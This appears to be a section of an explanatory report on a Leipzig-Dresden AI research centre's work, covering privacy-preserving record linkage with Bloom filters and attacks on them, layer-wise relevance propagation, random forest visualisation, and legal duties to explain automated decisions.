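The group's PRIMAT paper describes the risk of disclosure from unmodified Bloom filters as relatively high, which is why the toolbox includes hardening. The centre's project page says Bloom filters have been shown to provide "sufficient privacy protection", but it doesn't define "sufficient", and the claim is too strong for unmodified filters.

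Some evidence supports the more relaxed view. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded a project that repeated known attacks under more realistic conditions. Earlier tests often assumed that the attacker has a plain-text dataset in which every name is exactly as frequent as in the encoded one. Without that advantage, attacks succeed much less often, according to DFG's *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*.

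### The dispute over differential privacy

Hardening stops particular attacks but doesn't guarantee protection against new ones. Differential privacy, the mathematical limit that the centre uses when it trains models on health data, is also used in record linkage, where it seems to offer that guarantee. In the usual version, the hospital flips some randomly chosen bits of each Bloom filter before sending it. Ziyad, Christen and colleagues (2026) call this use "nonsensical" in *The use of differential privacy for privacy-preserving record linkage*.

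One of the critics, Lange, did much of the centre's work on private training. Another, Schnell, introduced Bloom filters to record linkage and proposed this kind of bit flipping with Christian Borgs in 2016.

Their main objection is that differential privacy hides whether a person's record is in the data, while record linkage has to find that person's record in another database. The noise added for differential privacy does little harm to a published average, but in a linkage it causes missed patients and false matches. A researcher who receives the linked data can't tell whether a patient is missing because there was no match or because the noise hid it.

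They also argue that bit flipping protects the wrong thing. It originally protected users' profiles, where each item in the filter was one of the user's interests and hiding a single interest made sense. In record linkage the items are letter pairs, and hiding one letter pair of a name does not hide the person.

The numbers are bad even for a single letter pair. If the filter uses k hash functions and the hospital flips each bit with probability f, the privacy budget is

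ε = k · ln((1 − f)/f)

With 20 hash functions and 20% of bits flipped, ε is 27.7, which allows a factor of about a trillion. On average, 16 of the 20 bits that belong to a letter pair stay unchanged. (Ziyad and colleagues give 18, but that figure fits a method that replaces the chosen bits with random values, which leaves about half of them unchanged.) To reach ε = 1, the hospital would have to flip almost 49% of the bits, and flipping 50% would turn the filter into pure noise.

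To test this, Ziyad and colleagues ran a basic frequency attack on North Carolina voter records. The table shows how many of the 20 most common values the attacker identified exactly.

| Details in one filter | No noise | 20% of bits flipped | 20% replaced with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Last name | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| First and last name | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Names and street address | 9 | 2 | 9 |
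| Names, street address and zip code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noise made no difference when a filter contained a single name, and it helped the attacker when a filter contained both names, perhaps because it made the filters easier to tell apart. It clearly improved privacy in only one case. The linkage test was the easiest possible, searching for exact copies of 1,000 records among about a million. With 20% of bits flipped, on average more than 84% still matched correctly, but the results were worse for people with short names. With 50% flipped, none matched correctly.

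The experiment is strong evidence against bit flipping but weaker evidence against Bloom filters. When a filter combined at least four details, the attack failed even without noise, so this test can't show whether noise would add protection there. A more advanced attack might do better. The attack also targeted the most common values, and learning that a record belongs to someone called Smith doesn't identify anyone.

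The results are more worrying for Mainzelliste, which by default keeps separate filters for first name, last name and date of birth because this improves matching. The attack decoded names completely when they were encoded separately, and an attacker who recovers both names and the birth date will usually know who the patient is.

The critics recommend choosing an encoding without known weaknesses instead of repairing a weak one afterwards. Their example is an earlier method by Ziyad and others. They say its only remaining known weakness is that the linkage unit still sees how similar the records are and could use that pattern to identify people. They also advise forming the groups for blocking from encoded details, since a very small group based on plain details can reveal that its members belong to a minority.

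### Checking matches that nobody may look at

Someone who links plain records can look at doubtful pairs and decide whether they match. With encoded records, privacy rules normally forbid this, and there is no list of correct matches to check against. Franke and colleagues point out that running times and group sizes can still reveal badly chosen settings. These measures can't show how many of the matches are wrong.

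This uncertainty may put hospitals off as much as the privacy risk does. *Exploring Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (Rohde, Christen and Rahm, 2025) presents a framework for testing methods on datasets with different kinds of errors before anyone uses the methods on patient records. The usefulness of these tests depends on how accurately one can guess what errors the real data contain. The centre also plans to give data owners indicators of how well a linkage has worked.

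In *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024), the group describes another approach, which allows a little human checking. A program first compares the encoded details of doubtful pairs one by one and settles most cases without using any plain text. People review the few that remain, seeing only part of the data, such as the details that differ. This improved the matches and made the result depend less on the original threshold, but it gives up some privacy for a small number of patients.

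### Use in German health research

The German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg leads the development of Mainzelliste, which now includes the Leipzig group's blocking methods. Cancer research networks, biobanks and patient registries, including one for cystic fibrosis, use the program. It can now take in and link a million patients in 51 minutes. Mainzelliste also works with plain names where a project's data protection rules allow it, so its popularity doesn't show how many projects rely on Bloom filters. The Leipzig group has also developed linkage infrastructure for hospitals in SMITH, a German medical informatics consortium, according to Database Group Leipzig's *Privacy Preserving Record Linkage (PPRL)*.

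Tremper and colleagues, who develop Mainzelliste, describe the history of Bloom filters as a "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and programmers. They consider the filters insufficient for some uses, such as data about particularly vulnerable groups. For these uses they offer secure multi-party computation, in which institutions calculate a result together by exchanging encrypted or masked values, so that none sees the others' data. This gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy without adding noise to the matches.

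The drawback is that such systems can be slow. Ziyad and colleagues cite one from 2018 that needed more than eight hours to link two databases of 10,000 records. The Mainzelliste version has nevertheless run in a pilot with eight German university medical centres, where it calculated only how many patients they had in common. OnkoFDZ, a cancer data project, uses it to link records from cancer registries, health insurers and hospitals. According to Tremper and colleagues, that linkage would not have been legally possible without the stronger guarantee.

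## How does the centre work on explanations and fairness?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the explanation method most closely linked to the centre, comes from Berlin. Alexander Binder and five colleagues published it in 2015, ten years before he became a professor in Leipzig. LRP scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. These scores are called attributions, and for a photo they form a heat map over the pixels.

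Binder spent most of the years in between in Singapore and Magdeburg. *Prof. Binder*, his page at his former university in Magdeburg (OVGU), lists papers on explaining models for tasks from image captioning to breast cancer diagnosis. One of them, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. Using LRP, Sebastian Lapuschkin, Binder and four colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright line on many of the horse photos. When they added the line to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

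The work described above was done outside the centre. In Leipzig, Binder wants to explain multimodal models, which combine text, images, sound and other data. According to *Explaining the Black Box* (2025), he expects large models to find any shortcut in their data, even one that people can't perceive. His 2025 paper from Leipzig still deals with ordinary image classifiers and the more basic problem of how much the numbers in a heat map can vary.

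### How LRP divides up a score

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives from the layer below, called activations, by weights and adds up the results. LRP works backwards through the same connections:

1. Take the model's score for one answer, such as "horse". This is the relevance of that output neuron.
2. For each input to the neuron, multiply its activation by its weight to get its contribution.
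3. Divide the neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.
4. If an input feeds several neurons, add up the shares it gets from all of them.
5. Repeat this for each layer down to the pixels.

In symbols, the relevance of input i is

R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / Σ_k a_k · w_kj) · R_j

where a is an activation, w a weight and j runs over the neurons that i feeds. Each neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

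Suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 1. Their contributions are 3 and 2, so a relevance of 5 divides into 3 and 2. But if the weights are 3 and −1.4, the contributions are 3 and −2.8, which add up to only 0.2. A relevance of 1 then divides into 3/0.2 = 15 and −2.8/0.2 = −14.

The total is still 1, but the heat map would show two very strong effects even though the inputs nearly cancelled out. The scores are also unstable. Changing the second weight from −1.4 to −1.45 changes them to 30 and −29, and the layers below can magnify them further.

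Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study two versions of LRP that avoid this. The β rule handles positive and negative contributions separately: the positive ones share 1 + β times the relevance, and the negative ones share −β times the relevance. The γ rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing, so that negative ones rarely cancel them. With the numbers from the second example, the rules give:

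| Rule | Score of first input | Score of second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15 | −14 |
| β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| β = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| γ = 100 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

With β = 0, the numbers are smaller, but the second input gets no score, even though it almost cancelled the first. A doctor looking at such a heat map would not see the evidence against a diagnosis.

### How steady is a heat map?

Researchers in medical imaging often run a model on several copies of an image with slightly different colours, because a single result may depend on chance variations in lighting or staining. They can also average the heat maps from these copies. Binder and his co-authors wanted to know how quickly this average stabilises as the number of copies grows.

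That depends on how widely a pixel's score can vary. For the β rule in a network with n layers and a starting relevance of 1, they proved that the range is at most 1 if β = 0, and otherwise at most

2^(n−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(n−1)

This formula doesn't include the size of the weights, unlike the corresponding formula for gradients, the main alternative to LRP. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For the γ rule, the bound holds only if γ is large enough compared with the negative contributions in the network.

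A standard theorem, Hoeffding's inequality, converts the range into a sufficient number of copies:

m = range² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Here t is the largest acceptable error in a pixel's average score and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With β = 0, 185 copies keep the error below 0.1 with a probability of 95%. But a small photo has about 50,000 pixels, so a relevance of 1 spread evenly gives each pixel only 0.00002, and an error of 0.1 would be 5,000 times as large. With β = 1 and ten layers, the range is 786,432 and the formula requires more than 100 trillion copies. The bounds show what the range depends on, but they are far too loose for a hospital to use in deciding how many copies to make.

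In the experiments, the team used three image classifiers and 1,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection. For each photo, they made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 copies with altered colours or added noise. They averaged the heat maps in each set and measured the distance between the two averages, since a small distance suggests that adding more copies would barely change the average.

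The typical distance for gradients was between 52 and about 78,000 times as large as for the β rule. Much of this may be only because gradients produce larger numbers, so the team also rescaled the averages to the same overall size. With β = 0, LRP was still steadier than gradients in every comparison, by a factor of 2.1 to 8.7. With β = 1, it was steadier in 31 of 36 comparisons, sometimes only slightly.

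The γ rule did well on the two older types of network but lost every rescaled comparison on the third, a transformer, where its distances were up to about five times those of gradients. This is a concern because other researchers have used the rule to explain transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Binder and colleagues did not check whether γ was large enough for their theorem to apply, and they don't claim that LRP is the best method overall.

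### Does it show what the model relies on?

A method that produced the same heat map for every model would be perfectly steady but explain nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing for this problem by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checking whether the heat map changes. If it still outlines the horse, it may only reflect edges in the photo. LRP heat maps change relatively little in this test, which is the main evidence for the objection that they can look convincing without showing what a model relies on.

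Binder and five colleagues replied in 2023, before he came to Leipzig. They showed that uninformative heat maps can easily get high scores on the test. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers doesn't change which neurons in the lower layers activate strongly, and that these neurons probably still contribute most to the output. Even a correct heat map should therefore stay partly the same.

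The 2025 paper gives another reason, which is that the β rule is insensitive to the overall size of the weights. Doubling all the weights leading into a neuron doubles the gradient but leaves LRP's proportions unchanged. This seems right because doubling every weight in a layer usually makes a model's scores larger without changing which answer wins. But randomising the weights changes their proportions as well as their size, so this answers only part of the objection.

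A more direct answer is to test the heat map against the model. Wojciech Samek, Binder and others published a procedure in 2017 in which the tester overwrites the highest-scoring regions first and records how fast the model's output falls. LRP has done well on such tests with several types of network, though Binder and his co-authors acknowledge that the reasons are poorly understood. Testers also have no known correct heat map to compare with. An overwritten photo is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason alone.

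The copyright line is better evidence than any general score, because the heat map suggested a specific shortcut and the picture of the car confirmed it. Without such an experiment, a heat map shows which pixels mattered but not which of their properties did. A doctor who sees high scores on a patch of skin can't tell whether the model responded to colour or texture. A heat map that looks sensible also doesn't prove that a model has no shortcuts.

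### Making sense of a hundred decision trees

Many researchers use random forests instead of neural networks for data in tables, such as laboratory values. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case by a series of questions, for example whether a glass sample's calcium content is above 8.3%, until it reaches an answer. One small tree is easy to read, while a forest is usually more accurate but much harder to follow.

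*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) groups similar trees in a random forest so that users can study a few groups. Existing tools mostly show every tree or condense the forest into a single summary. Christofer Meinecke is the only one of the paper's five authors who works at the centre.

The method treats each path through a tree as a rule that allows a certain range for every feature. The distance between two ranges is

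1 − overlap / length of the longer range

For example, the ranges 0 to 8 and 4 to 10 overlap by 4, and the longer one has length 8, so their distance is 0.5. The distance between two rules is the average over all features. For each rule in one tree, the program finds the closest rule in the other tree that leads to the same answer, then averages these distances. If there is no such rule, it counts the distance as 1.

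Two trees that apply the same tests in a different order therefore have a distance of 0, which makes sense because they give the same result for every case. A weakness is that averaging can hide a crucial difference. With nine features, two rules that have contradictory conditions on barium but the same conditions on the other eight features have a distance of only 0.11, although no sample could satisfy both.

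The system then displays each group in two new charts. The Feature Plot has one row per level of the trees, and wider blocks mark features that the trees use more often at that level. The Rule Plot has one column for each rule in the group's most typical tree. The system assigns each remaining rule in the group to the nearest column and shades the ranges that many rules share.

The team demonstrated this on a public dataset of glass samples with nine features and six types of glass. The forest classified 84% of samples correctly, but mistook a quarter of one type of building glass for another. In two groups of trees, the first question was always about barium, and many samples got a correct answer after a few steps. Trees in another group often began with magnesium or sodium and needed more complicated rules, a difference between groups that a single summary tree could have hidden.

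There is little evidence that people benefit, because only two experts tried the system. They rated its usability at 70 and 82.5 out of 100 (the average for software is 68). Both could name the most important features and the most frequent error, but they were unsure whether they had found all the reasons for a misclassification. The entire approach depends on how well the groups represent the whole forest, which one expert could not judge. Sondag and colleagues also acknowledge that the system lacks a proper way to trace how the forest handled a particular case.

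For language systems, the centre aims instead for argument-based explanations, though *Responsible AI* gives no method or results. Such an explanation would set out the reasons for and against an answer and show which prevailed. It would face the same objection as a heat map, since a program can produce good arguments that had nothing to do with its answer.

### Explanation as a legal duty

Someone who is refused a bank loan wants an explanation of that decision rather than of the model in general. Lauber-Rönsberg's project at the centre is about what the law should require in such cases. According to TU Dresden's *Transparency as a prerequisite for trustworthy AI*, the project covers data protection, competition and consumer protection law.

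The project's clearest conclusions come from a May 2021 workshop with speakers from theology, communication studies and computer science. It dealt with companies because most of the debate had been about governments. When the police use AI, transparency helps citizens control public power. In their background paper, *Workshop*, Lauber-Rönsberg and Lehr (2021) argued that transparency between a company and its customers instead makes up for unequal knowledge, so that customers can make informed decisions, and helps to settle who is liable.

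Lehr (2021) reported in *Wie ethisch sollten Systeme mit Künstlicher Intelligenz sein?* that the participants rejected some popular reasons for demanding transparency. They thought human dignity and public acceptance of AI were each at most a limited justification in the private sector. They also concluded that the need for rules depends on the application, not on whether it uses AI. They cared most that transparency preserves people's standing as subjects and makes them feel that they have influence and can have errors corrected. That feeling is a weak standard if taken literally, because a company could create it without giving customers any real way to change a decision.

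Their most practical conclusion was that scientific and everyday explanations take different forms. A scientific explanation describes how a result came about, while an everyday one usually answers "why" or "why not", often by comparison, and depends on who is answering. For example, a rejected borrower may ask why the bank approved a neighbour with the same salary. LRP scores for forty items in the application would help a developer look for errors, but someone would still have to turn them into an answer the borrower can use.

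EU law has since moved in a similar direction. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the "logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and Lauber-Rönsberg had listed the meaning of that phrase among the project's questions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on it in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result, much like the comparisons considered at the workshop.

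The EU adopted the AI Act three years after the workshop. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the organisation that made the decision. DSRI, a German foundation for law and computing, points out that organisations can give this explanation only if the provider has built the system to be explainable.

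How much the new right will help is uncertain. A manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) notes that Article 86 doesn't specify what information a company has to give. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right adds little to the GDPR after the Court of Justice's broad reading of the rules on automated decisions. The centre's own prototypes are mostly unaffected because the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, as *Auswirkungen der KI-Verordnung auf die Forschung* (Lauber-Rönsberg, 2025) explains. A bank that used one of these prototypes to assess customers could not rely on that exemption.

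### Little published work on fairness

In a March 2021 talk, Lauber-Rönsberg listed discriminatory results among the main legal challenges of AI. Her slides, *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für eine vertrauenswürdige KI* (2021), included the British government's attempt to award school grades by algorithm. Explanations alone aren't enough to judge whether such a system is fair, because one also has to compare groups, for example by checking whether a hiring program rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women.

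The centre has published very little on fairness, although it lists fairness first among the qualities of trustworthy technology. TU Dresden mentions minority protection as a subject of other projects there. Two Dresden professors seem well placed to do such work. According to *AI Professors*, Michael Färber develops search and recommender systems for scientific papers, which could favour authors who are already well known, and Simon Razniewski studies language models. Neither appears to have made bias the main subject of a study since joining in 2024. The closest is a 2025 paper in which Razniewski and three colleagues extracted 101 million factual statements from GPT-4o-mini and examined bias as one of several properties.

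Bias does appear in the centre's teaching. In slides for environmental researchers, Haase (2025) warns that users sometimes have to tell an AI system explicitly to avoid bias. The example, adapted from material by Matthias Täschner of the centre, is a request for a picture of a scientist explaining something to colleagues. A few pictures can illustrate a stereotype, but measuring how common it is would require generating hundreds from the same request and counting who appears as the scientist.

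The centre's most concrete figures on unequal treatment come from its privacy research, which found, for example, that rural residents are more exposed and that people with short names are affected by more linkage errors. These studies measured who is at risk when privacy protection fails or causes errors, but not whether a model's decisions favour one group over another.
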